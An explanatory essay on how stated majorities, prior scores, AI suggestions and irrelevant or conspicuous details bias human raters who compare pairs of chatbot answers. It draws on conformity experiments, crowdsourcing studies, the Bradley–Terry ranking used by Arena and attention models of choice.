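# Bandwagon and attentional biases in crowdsourced comparisons of AI-generated answers

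## What is a pairwise preference study, and what counts as a bias in one?

In a pairwise preference study, people called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on these studies because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. For example, nobody can mark a travel plan right or wrong, but most people can say which of two plans they would rather follow. Some raters are volunteers, and many are crowd workers, who take on short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

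Raters' choices are useful only to the extent that they depend on the answers. In general, people's choices also depend on what others have chosen, on irrelevant details and on whatever stands out, and there is no obvious reason rating chatbots should be an exception. Researchers test for this by placing something beside the answers, such as a made-up vote count, and checking whether the choices change.

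### The task

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. The question is whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre, and a reference sentence beneath it states that Sartre was born in 1905 and Elizabeth died in 1603. Answer A says in one sentence that there is no evidence she read him. Answer B says no outright, gives the dates of both lives, and adds that Elizabeth did not read or write French. The worker has to choose which answer is more coherent, given the question and the reference, using buttons for System A and System B, with no option for a tie.

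Choosing between these answers is harder than it looks. Answer A is true but oddly cautious about something impossible. Answer B explains why it is impossible, but its remark about French goes beyond the reference sentence, so a worker who wonders whether the remark is true has to leave the page and look it up. Workers had little financial reason to do that, since Koo and colleagues paid $2.50 for thirty pairs, a little over eight cents each. The workers had approval rates above 97%, had completed more than 10,000 tasks and had passed three practice questions, but these requirements test diligence rather than knowledge of Tudor history.

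A much-cited public version of the task runs on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena leaves a vote out of the ranking if the visitor already knew them, according to its *FAQ*. Visitors are unpaid but can use the models for free, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes to rank 427 models, according to Arena (2026).

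Chiang and colleagues had raters compare pairs of answers instead of marking each out of ten because they saw no easy way to hold so many strangers to one grading rubric. A harsh rater and a lenient one may give the same answer a four and an eight, yet agree on which of two answers is better. Later evidence supports this choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that raters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. They examined 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed unchanged between May 2023 and August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

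A rater's severity affects both answers alike, so it shouldn't bias a pairwise comparison, but an influence that affects only one answer still can.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each AI model has a single number, its strength s, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

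P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A has a strength of 1.2 and B a strength of 0.8, the gap is 0.4 and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so A should win about six votes in ten. Equal strengths give an even chance. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change these chances, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it.

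The votes are known but the strengths are not, so the strengths have to be estimated from the votes. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that ran the site in its early years, does this with a logistic regression. Each vote is coded as 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost, and the software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Because the site shows some pairs more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. They then calculate a confidence interval for each strength. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the list.

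Buyers and developers use the resulting leaderboards to choose among models. Developers also use pairwise votes to train reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer and guide a chatbot's training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that each answer in reward-model training data typically appears in only one comparison, so there are no repeat votes to average out a mistake.

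The formula has no term for a vote count shown beside an answer, or for the answer's position on the screen. Anything that consistently moves votes towards a model raises its s, whether or not the increase is deserved, unless the analyst adds a term for it. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a bias in these votes towards the model on the left, and another towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each. In the simplest case, the gap sA − sB becomes sA − sB + c, where c is the advantage of being on the left. Analysts can use this method to correct only for influences that were recorded.

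### Cues and the names of the biases

A cue is anything a rater can see that may influence the choice but has no bearing on the quality of the answers. A majority cue is a statement or display of what other people chose, whether true or false. On the Sartre screen, Koo and colleagues put one directly below the two answers, a note that 85% of people believe System A is better, using a figure they had invented. An irrelevant-detail cue is a sentence about one of the two systems that has no connection with its answer. Another of their screens asks whether Helen Keller ever read a novel by J. K. Rowling, and below the answers is a statement that System B likes to eat apples and oranges.

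These biases are defined by their effect on choices. A bandwagon effect is a shift towards the option that other people supposedly prefer. An attentional bias is a shift caused by details that draw attention but are irrelevant to quality, and a salience bias is a shift towards a conspicuous feature. These tasks record clicks, not eye movements, so attention is a hypothesized cause of attentional bias.

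"Attentional bias" means different things in different fields. Clinical psychologists use it for attention drawn to threatening or emotional material, as when an anxious person looks first at the angry face in a crowd. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 127 papers on human-computer interaction, describes a related use in work on health habits, where the term means giving priority to a certain type of stimulus. Koo and colleagues use it to mean distraction by irrelevant text. A sentence about apples and oranges is neither threatening nor emotional, so the clinical findings are weak evidence about this kind of distraction.

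The meaning of "salience" varies just as much. Koo and colleagues use it only for length, so an evaluator has a salience bias if it favours longer answers or shorter ones. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2021), use it for anything that stands out. Their running example is a worker who judges whether products match the search "paella pan" and favours one because its title is in capital letters or its photograph is good. They class irrelevant information separately, under the halo effect, which Boonprakong and colleagues explain as the tendency to rate attractive people more favourably. "Bandwagon effect" is used more consistently, with "groupthink" and "herd instinct" as near-synonyms. Boonprakong and colleagues counted 92 distinct biases in the papers they reviewed, after merging synonyms, and 22 cases in which a paper named a bias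 without clearly defining it. It is safer to look at what an experimenter varied than to trust the label, since a result about length tells us little about capital letters.

Sorting these biases by whether their source is outside or inside the answers is more useful than sorting them by name. The majority note and the sentence about fruit are outside the answers, so an experimenter can add them, delete them or attach them to the other answer without changing a word of either answer. Length and format are part of the answers themselves. Making answer B as short as answer A means cutting it, and the cut may remove the dates that make it convincing. When a rater prefers the longer answer, the choice alone doesn't show whether they responded to its length or its content.

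Koo and colleagues divide biases differently, into "implicit" ones, which appear when an evaluator simply compares two texts, and "induced" ones, which require extra information or a changed instruction. They class a preference for whichever answer comes first as implicit, even though order is not part of either answer and an experimenter can reverse it. The important distinction for designing a test is whether the experimenter can change the suspected influence without changing the answers.

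### Deviation from what?

Boonprakong and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from a norm, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are norms. A rater who clicks at random will make many poor choices, but these are not systematic because they don't lean in any direction.

The norm is harder to establish. For the question of what 17 times 23 comes to, the norm is 391, but people can disagree about which of two true answers about Sartre reads better without anyone being wrong. Boonprakong and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who disputes that a norm of rationality always exists. Draws and colleagues accept that crowd tasks often lack an objectively true answer, but insist that whoever runs the task settle on a specific criterion for when bias is present. This seems right, because without one, any choice the researcher dislikes could count as biased. Three criteria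 are available for pairwise tasks: agreement with experts, the same rater's choice without the cue, and consistency when the cue moves from one answer to the other.

Agreement with experts is the most familiar standard for judging crowd votes. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again. The students did not know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Arena's visitors agreed with an individual expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases involving one weaker model, but only 79.4% involving the other. In that second set, the crowd agreed with one of the experts more often than the two experts agreed with each other, so careless voting does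 not explain all of the disagreement. Chiang and colleagues attributed much of it to questions with no single right answer, and most of the rest to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

Those mistakes are not enough to show a bias. Visitors gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. A lean towards the weaker model could explain the gap, but so could random slips, which pull any lopsided result towards an even split. Slips in roughly one vote in ten would produce a gap of this size. Disagreement with experts shows that something is wrong with the votes or with the experts, but not that a cue caused it.

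The rater's own choice without the cue is a more direct standard. Researchers can show a rater the Sartre pair without the note about the 85%, record the choice, then show the pair again with the note and treat any change as the note's effect. But a rater who remembers the first choice may repeat it to be consistent. To avoid this, researchers can show the pair without the note to one randomly chosen group and with the note to another, though this comparison gives only an average shift and doesn't identify whose choices the note changed.

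This standard can also contradict the first. A rater might pick answer B without a note because it is fuller, while a historian rejects B because of the sentence about French. If the note in favour of A then moves the rater to A, the vote is biased relative to the uncued choice but now agrees with the historian. Both verdicts are correct, since one concerns whether the vote is independent and the other whether it is right. Independence matters when counting votes even if the cue favours the right answer, because a vote that follows a note is partly a copy of the note and adds less information than it appears to.

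A cue-swap design tests whether a rater's choice stays the same when the cue moves, so it requires neither experts nor a version of the pair without the cue. The rater sees the same pair twice, with the cue on a different answer each time. Koo and colleagues used this design to test false majority statistics. For each question they drew fifteen pairs of answers, then made fifteen more by moving the statistic to the other system. A rater who attends only to the answers should make the same choice both times. If the choice follows the cue instead, at least one of the two votes cannot be explained by the answers.

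Raters who have no view and guess will also change sides, and will sometimes appear to follow the note by luck. A rater with a strong preference may choose the same answer both times even though the note had some influence. The design also works only for features that an experimenter can move from one answer to the other. Moving the note's 85% figure from System A to System B takes a second, but swapping the lengths of the two answers would require writing two new ones.

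## Why do people follow a stated majority, and how strongly do crowd workers do so?

A rater who is told that most people prefer System A may follow them for two reasons, which the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard gave their usual names in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Under informational influence, the rater accepts the majority's preference as evidence that System A is better. Under normative influence, the rater does what others expect, perhaps to avoid being the odd one out. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A dinner guest who praises a dish she dislikes because the whole table is praising it shows only normative influence, and a chess player who learns from an opponent's move without wanting to please the opponent shows only informational influence.

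Crowd workers sit alone at a screen, with nobody there to disapprove of their choices. A vote count beside two answers should therefore have little effect if people follow majorities only to avoid embarrassment, but it may be enough to sway them if they follow because they think the majority knows something.

### The line experiments

The best-known evidence that people follow a majority comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question people almost always answer correctly when alone. Each student answered aloud just after a group of apparent peers, who were secretly working for Asch, had all named the same wrong line. The 123 students gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials.

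More recent experiments have produced similar figures. In a 2023 replication, *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader seated each of 210 students at the University of Bern among five confederates. Students paid a flat fee gave the wrong answer in 33% of the trials in which the group was wrong, and almost never when the group was right. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second successful replication, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, with a rate of 35.4%. Franzen and Mader also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications that found an average of 25%, so the typical rate may be somewhat lower.

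Asch's procedure combines both kinds of influence. The student hears several people agree on an answer, which is evidence that it is right, and has to contradict them to their faces to answer differently, which is uncomfortable. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences in an experiment with 101 students. In one version, three confederates sat in the room and answered aloud. In another, partitions hid the students from one another. Each student answered by pressing a button and watched lights that supposedly showed the other three students' choices, but an accomplice controlled the lights.

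Each student judged 36 sets of lines, and the others were unanimously wrong on 24 of them. Students gave the group's wrong answer an average of 7.08 times when face to face and 5.92 times behind the partitions, whereas Asch's students who judged alone averaged well under one error. Removing the audience reduced the effect only slightly, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students were treating the others' answers as evidence. Some of the remaining errors may still have been normative, because many students didn't realise that nobody could identify them.

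Normative influence became much stronger when the students had a reason to feel like a group. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the students behind partitions that they belonged to one of twenty competing groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. Although the prize gave these students more reason to be accurate, they made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as the others behind partitions. Seven of the fifteen said afterwards, without prompting, that they felt an obligation to the other members of their group.

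Other students wrote down their answers before they saw anyone else's. Some wrote on unsigned sheets that they later threw away, and others signed their sheets and handed them in. The table gives the average number of errors in the group's direction, out of a possible 24.

| | Nothing written first | Own answer written, unsigned | Own answer written and signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
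| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer first prevented most of the errors, but it helped less when students behind partitions wrote on a children's magic pad and wiped it clean after each trial. They made an average of 3.90 errors. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt like a public commitment even without a signature.

Students also followed the group more often when they were less sure of themselves. When the experimenter took the lines away before anyone answered, errors rose from 2.20 to 2.60 per series of 18 judgments. A rater who compares two AI answers about an unfamiliar subject is probably much less sure than someone comparing lines from memory.

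A crowd worker's situation is most like that of the participants in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment who sat behind partitions and weren't offered Broadway tickets. But the worker still has a reason to meet the expectations of the requester, who posted the task and decides whether to pay for it. A worker may suspect that the requester will check answers against the stated majority, and a wish to satisfy the requester is normative influence under Deutsch and Gerard's definition. An experimenter who sees only the clicks can't tell whether a worker followed the majority for this reason or because they believed it was right.

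Paying people for correct answers does not consistently reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader paid about half of their students an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate fell from 33% to 25%. But earlier studies that they review had mixed results. In one, by Baron and colleagues, a reward for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In the study closest to crowd work, Bhanot and Williamson gave 391 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk sixty trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer beside each. Paying for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often.

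These results make sense if much of the influence is informational. People gain by trusting their eyes when they can see which line is longer, but if they don't know the capital of Burkina Faso, they gain by copying others who might. Copying then becomes more attractive as the payment for a correct answer rises.

### Is following a mistake?

People who copy a trivia answer are using the evidence they have, and sometimes a rater who follows a majority is doing the same. Suppose a rater is 60% sure that answer A is better than answer B, and then learns that most people chose B. Suppose also that majorities on questions like this are right 70% of the time. If A is really better, the chance of seeing a majority for B is 30%, and if B is better, it is 70%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the rater's new belief in A:

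P(A is better, given a majority for B) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The rater should now think B is probably better and switch. A rater who began 85% sure of A would drop to about 71% and should stay with A. In general, a rater should switch when the majority's reliability exceeds the rater's initial confidence.

If seven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 71% of the time. So a rater who is no better than the others, and knows it, has a good reason to defer to the majority.

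The calculation holds only if the majority is real. Koo and colleagues invented their 85% figure and placed it beside each answer in turn, so it carries no information. A rater who knew this would remain 60% sure of A. Because the rater doesn't know, following the note may be sensible, but the resulting vote is still a poor measure of the two answers.

Telling people what the majority chose can spoil a study that needs independent votes, even when that majority is real. If forty people in a hundred switch their votes to match the first sixty, the final count doesn't show how many votes were independent.

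On questions of taste, it is unclear what the 70% would mean. If a rater likes a chatty answer and most people like a terse one, the rater isn't wrong. A majority may help people guess what they will enjoy, as a full restaurant does, but a rater who has read both answers has less need to guess. People follow majorities on such questions anyway. Franzen and Mader asked their students five yes-or-no questions about politics after the confederates had answered, and randomised whether the confederates gave one set of answers or its opposite. 72% of students supported more power for trade unions when the group did, compared with 29% when it didn't. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered aloud, so normative influence may account for much of this.

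Some people instead avoid whatever is popular, which economists call the snob effect. A rater could also move away from a stated majority out of suspicion. If the rater in the example thought that majorities were right only 40% of the time, a majority for B would raise their belief in A from 60% to about 69%. An average can hide these raters. If a majority note moves 20 raters in 100 towards an answer and 15 away from it, the vote shifts by only five points, even though 35 votes changed.

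### How early votes lock in an error

When raters vote in turn and can see earlier votes, a few early mistakes can decide the result. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modeled this process in 1992 and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose that each rater, judging alone, identifies the better answer 80% of the time. The first rater votes for their own view. If the second rater agrees, the vote is two to none. If the second rater disagrees, the two opinions are evenly balanced, and we assume that the second rater then votes for their own view. That leaves the vote tied, so the third rater, like the first, has only their own view to go on.

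When the vote is two to none, a third rater who disagrees has one opinion against two equally reliable ones, and so votes with the majority. The fourth rater can work out that the third would have voted this way whatever their own opinion, so the third vote adds no information. The fourth rater also follows the majority, as does everyone afterwards.

Two consecutive raters who are each right 80% of the time are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again. An item therefore eventually ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 5.9%. If eleven such raters vote without seeing one another's choices, their majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

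More raters would reduce the second figure further but have no effect on the first. A cascade begins after about three votes on average, and later votes only repeat the majority's choice. A final count of eleven votes to none can therefore reflect just two people's opinions, but anyone who sees only that count will take it for overwhelming agreement.

The raters in this example are behaving sensibly, since a rater who joins a cascade is right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% alone. But the person counting the votes loses information, because votes in a cascade don't reveal the raters' private opinions. Real raters behave less consistently, and those who ignore the earlier votes keep adding information, so the 5.9% illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict the error rate on any particular website.

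### Crowd workers shown a tally

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested whether crowd workers follow a tally of earlier votes. Workers read a short description of a topic and then a document, and marked whether the document was relevant to the topic. Search engineers have used such judgments for decades to evaluate their systems. The documents were web pages, news stories and medical articles that experts for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already judged. Each item therefore had an expert label to check against, unlike most questions put to a chatbot. When workers saw only the topic and the document, they matched the expert label about 80% of the time.

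In his first bandwagon experiment, Eickhoff drew 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant topic-document pairs from each of the three collections. Beside the two choices, he displayed invented tallies of how many of ten previous workers had picked each one. The more people had supposedly called a document relevant, the more likely the next worker was to call it relevant, whether or not it was. The effect was somewhat stronger towards "relevant" than towards "not relevant", and tallies between 4 and 6 out of 10 had no considerable effect. One would expect near-even tallies to have little effect if workers treated them as evidence, since an even split supports neither side.

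Eickhoff plots these probabilities but doesn't give exact values, so the size of the effect is easier to judge from his second experiment. There he showed workers the actual votes of earlier workers, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Workers also agreed with the existing majority much more often as the number of visible votes grew, while agreement on the same documents rose only slightly when the votes were hidden. Eickhoff attributes the drop in accuracy to later workers following early workers' mistakes.

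That explanation doesn't fully account for how visible votes could make workers less accurate, because later workers can follow early correct votes too. Someone who copied a randomly chosen earlier vote would be right as often as the earlier workers were, and someone who followed the majority of several independent votes would usually do better. In the last example, the cascade raised individual accuracy from 80% to 94%.

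The mistakes may have been concentrated on misleading documents. If two thirds of the documents are so easy that everyone judges them correctly, and the remaining third fool 60% of workers, then workers who judge alone are right 80% of the time. Once cascades form, accuracy on the misleading third falls from 40% to about 31%, and overall accuracy falls to about 77%. The easy documents can't make up for this because accuracy on them is already 100%. Alternatively, workers who saw a tally may have read less carefully. Eickhoff's figures don't separate the two explanations, but the first would be especially damaging when workers judge AI answers, since a fluent answer with a hidden factual error is likely to fool most readers.

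Eickhoff then ran a larger experiment to compare the bandwagon effect with three other biases. He sampled 500 pairs from each of nine sets of NIST judgments and paid three cents a label. One group of workers did the plain task, and a second saw the true tally of earlier votes. A third saw irrelevant facts about the document, about half of them marked "unknown". In an earlier test, marking all of these facts unknown had reduced the share of "relevant" labels from 59% to 44%. A fourth group ranked three documents, including a decoy that was similar to another irrelevant document but worse. Earlier, such a decoy had raised the share of workers who ranked the better of the two first from 12% to 35%. The last group had to guess before seeing the document.

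| What the workers saw | Share of labels that matched the experts |
|---|---|
| Topic and document only | 0.79 |
| Three documents, including a decoy | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant facts, some marked "unknown" | 0.70 |
| True tally of earlier votes | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant facts first, then the document | 0.63 |
| The four biased versions combined by majority vote | 0.69 |

The tally lowered workers' performance by ten percentage points overall. The drop was only one point on two of the three medical sets, where workers struggled even without a tally, but 22 points on the last of the news sets. The difference was statistically significant in six of the nine sets.

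Combining the four biased versions didn't restore the lost accuracy. Eickhoff found that a majority vote across them was right 69% of the time, but it should have been right about 76% of the time or more if their errors had been independent. Either the biases led to the same wrong labels, or the same documents were hard in every version.

Eickhoff gives the total as 135,000 labels, but nine sets, five versions of the task, 500 pairs and three workers per pair make 67,500, half as many. It is also unclear whether the accuracies describe single votes or the majority of the three workers. If they describe majorities, copying alone could explain most of the drop. Three independent workers who are each right 70.5% of the time produce a majority that is right 79% of the time. If the second and third workers copy the first, the majority is right only 70.5% of the time, close to the 69% in the table.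 In that case, the tally may have simply removed the benefit of asking three people, without much harming anyone's individual judgment.

The biased labels also produced rankings of search systems that agreed less closely with expert-based rankings. Eickhoff used each set of labels to rank systems entered in past NIST competitions, and compared each ranking with the one based on expert labels. He measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the eight competitions he could test, the correlation was about 0.86 for labels from the plain task and 0.74 for labels collected with a tally shown. In one competition with 39 entries, it fell from 0.86 to 0.65.

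Finally, Eickhoff trained two ranking programs on the labels and scored their rankings against the experts' judgments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. On web pages, a neural network scored 0.30 when trained on labels from the plain task and 0.20 when trained on labels from workers who saw a tally. BM25, an older word-matching formula that needs no training, scored 0.24. The network trained on the tally labels also did worse than BM25 on the news stories and medical articles. The other program, LambdaMART, lost only 0.01 to 0.04 with the tally labels and stayed ahead of BM25 on all three collections.

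Eickhoff's experiments are good evidence that crowd workers follow a tally even when nobody is watching, and that a true tally can do harm. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is when workers compare AI answers, because his workers mostly judged one document at a time, on a question with an expert answer. In Koo and colleagues' study, workers instead chose between two answers shown alongside a false statistic.

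### Earlier scores and AI suggestions

Deutsch and Gerard noted that informational influence doesn't require other people. Someone who misjudges the length of a line might change their mind after reading a measuring instrument, which isn't conformity. Raters often see numbers and suggestions of this kind beside what they are judging. Psychologists call it anchoring when a judgment stays too close to an initial piece of information.

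The guess-first version of Eickhoff's task shows that an anchor can bias workers even when it contains almost no information. Workers first saw only the topic, the document's age and length, and a random number called the "k-Index", and had to say whether the document was relevant. In a preliminary test, these guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Workers then saw the document and could change their answer, but their accuracy rose to only 67%, the lowest in his comparison, while workers who saw everything at once reached 81%. This is roughly what we would expect if workers kept their blind guess 44% of the time and otherwise judged with 81% accuracy. The loss disappeared when Eickhoff showed the document first.

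In the line experiments, students who wrote down their own answer first were better at resisting a wrong majority, because their first answer rested on good evidence. But many of Eickhoff's workers stuck to their first answer without good evidence for it, so early commitment makes people more likely to keep a bad judgment as well as a good one.

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, looked for anchoring in ratings of chatbots. They trained three small chatbots on Reddit conversations and had 77 crowd workers rate the replies for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. About half the workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100 beside it. These workers gave ratings closer to 100 than the others did, and generally agreed with one another more.

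Researchers usually treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, and earlier work had recommended a scored reference to increase it. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement may come from the anchor. This is plausible, but a reference also gives workers a useful common scale. Without one, a worker who treats 10 as excellent and another who treats 1,000 as excellent can disagree on every number while holding the same opinion. The workers also saw the text of the reference reply, which may have helped them judge what a good reply looks like. The experiment shows that the reference as a whole moved the ratings, but it does not separate the benefit of a common scale from an undue pull towards 100.

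A suggestion from an AI system can also act as an anchor, and many companies now have people check AI-proposed labels instead of writing their own. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could choose which were wrong and in what way.

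Workers caught 82% of the errors that were typos in numbers, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. This is consistent with Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people follow others more when they are unsure. But every worker in the experiment saw a suggestion, so no comparison group read the tables without one. Workers would probably have missed some of the errors anyway, because the rules were hard to apply.

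For half of the workers, the supposed AI's first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Beck and colleagues expected this to affect how workers treated the remaining seven, but it made no meaningful difference. Workers' general attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier, did predict their behaviour. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This makes sense if workers treat a suggestion as evidence, since people who trust a source give its claims more weight. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ from the rest in other ways that affect accuracy.

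The experiment also found that people accept suggestions to save effort, a reason that is neither informational nor normative. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. In a pairwise task, both buttons take the same effort to press, but reading two long answers takes much more effort than reading a one-line majority note. A worker who earns a few cents per pair may follow the note because it is quicker.

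## How can an irrelevant or conspicuous detail tip a choice between two answers?

Unlike a note saying that most people prefer one answer, the statement that System B likes to eat apples and oranges doesn't look like evidence about which answer is better. A rater who wants to choose well therefore has no obvious reason to favor System B because of it. Koo and colleagues count an AI evaluator as distracted by such a sentence if it prefers the system named there or gives significantly fewer valid responses. These two errors may have different causes.

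The sentence could influence human raters in at least four ways. It might make them spend longer on answer B, or make it harder for them to judge how good the two answers are. They might also take it as a hint from the researcher, or like a system more because it is described as enjoying fruit. Several of these effects could occur together, but they lead to different predictions.

### Longer looks

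People tend to choose the option they have looked at longer. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, explain this with a model now known as the attentional drift-diffusion model. It represents a person's leaning between options A and B as a single number, which starts at zero and changes every millisecond. The person chooses A if the number reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. The average change per millisecond depends on where the person is looking:

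Looking at A: d(VA − θVB)

Looking at B: d(θVA − VB)

VA and VB are the values of the two options to that person, and d sets the speed of the process. θ, which lies between 0 and 1, discounts the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if θ is 0, the option out of view doesn't count. Random noise also moves the running total at every step, so the same person may choose differently on another occasion.

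Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 people choosing snacks. Participants rated 70 foods, chose between 100 pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and then ate the food they had chosen in one randomly selected pair. The best fit for the whole group was θ = 0.3, so a food counted for 30% of its value while the person looked at the other one. Estimates for individuals varied widely around an average of 0.52. Participants chose the food they had rated higher 78% of the time, and when two foods had similar ratings, they were more likely to choose the one they had looked at longer.

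Suppose a rater compares two AI answers in the same way, and each is worth 3. With θ = 0.3, the leaning moves at d(3 − 0.9) = 2.1d towards A while the rater looks at A, and just as fast towards B while the rater looks at B. If the rater spends 60% of the looking time on A, the average drift is

0.6 × 2.1d − 0.4 × 2.1d = 0.42d towards A.

To turn this into a probability, we can use the values that Krajbich and colleagues estimated for snacks, d = 0.0002 per millisecond and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02. If we treat the looks as a steady 60:40 mixture, the chance of choosing A is

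P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.42d/σ²)) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.42)) ≈ 0.60.

A rater who values the answers equally would therefore choose A about 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the rater valued B at 4 and A still at 3, the same extra attention would raise A's chance of being chosen from 34% to 46%. The rater would still choose B more often, but B's lead would shrink from 32 percentage points to 8.

Drawing attention to one of two terrible answers should make raters less likely to choose it. If both answers have values of −3, looking at A moves the leaning away from A, at a rate of d(−3 + 0.9) = −2.1d. This is consistent with earlier experiments with food, in which people would pay more for a food they liked the longer they considered it, but less for one they disliked.

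The sentence about fruit appears below both answers, so a rater who reads it is not looking at System B's answer. According to the model, the sentence will help System B only if it draws the rater's attention back to that answer and the answer is reasonably good. A conspicuous feature within an answer, such as a word in capital letters, has a more direct effect because anyone looking at it is already looking at the answer.

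People may also look longer at an option because they already prefer it, rather than the reverse. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated that when time is limited, it is best to look at options that seem both valuable and uncertain. A sensible rater might therefore spend more time on the answer that already looks better, and then choose it for the same reason. In the snack experiment, the length of most individual looks didn't depend on how much the person liked the food, which makes this explanation less likely there. Reading is different, because a rater may abandon a bad answer after one paragraph.

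### Weaker use of the evidence

In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that irrelevant information makes people rely less on relevant information. In one experiment, participants judged how likely a person was to be a child abuser. Worrying facts about the person influenced these judgments less when the description also included irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts made the whole description seem less typical of an abuser, even though they weren't evidence of innocence.

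If the sentence about fruit has this effect, raters will make less use of the difference between the two answers, and their choices will move closer to an even split. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, provides a convenient way to distinguish this from a shift towards System B. He writes the log-odds of choosing A, which are the logarithm of A's chance divided by B's, as

log-odds of A = η + βΔ

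Here Δ is how much better A is on careful consideration, β is how strongly that difference affects the rater's choice, and η is a lean towards one answer that is unrelated to Δ. A sentence that attracts votes to the system it names changes η, and dilution reduces β.

The table shows both effects for a pair in which raters choose A 70% of the time when there is no sentence. In one row, the sentence adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the system it names, and in the other it halves β.

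| Effect of the sentence | No sentence | Sentence about A | Sentence about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the named system | 70% choose A | 78% choose A | 61% choose A |
| Dilution | 70% choose A | 60% choose A | 60% choose A |

An experimenter who tested only the sentence about B would have trouble telling these apart, since A's share falls to about 60% either way. Moving the sentence to A makes the difference obvious. Ordinary votes are even less informative. Xing proves that one cannot in general use them to separate the quality of the answers from the rater's attention and prior leanings.

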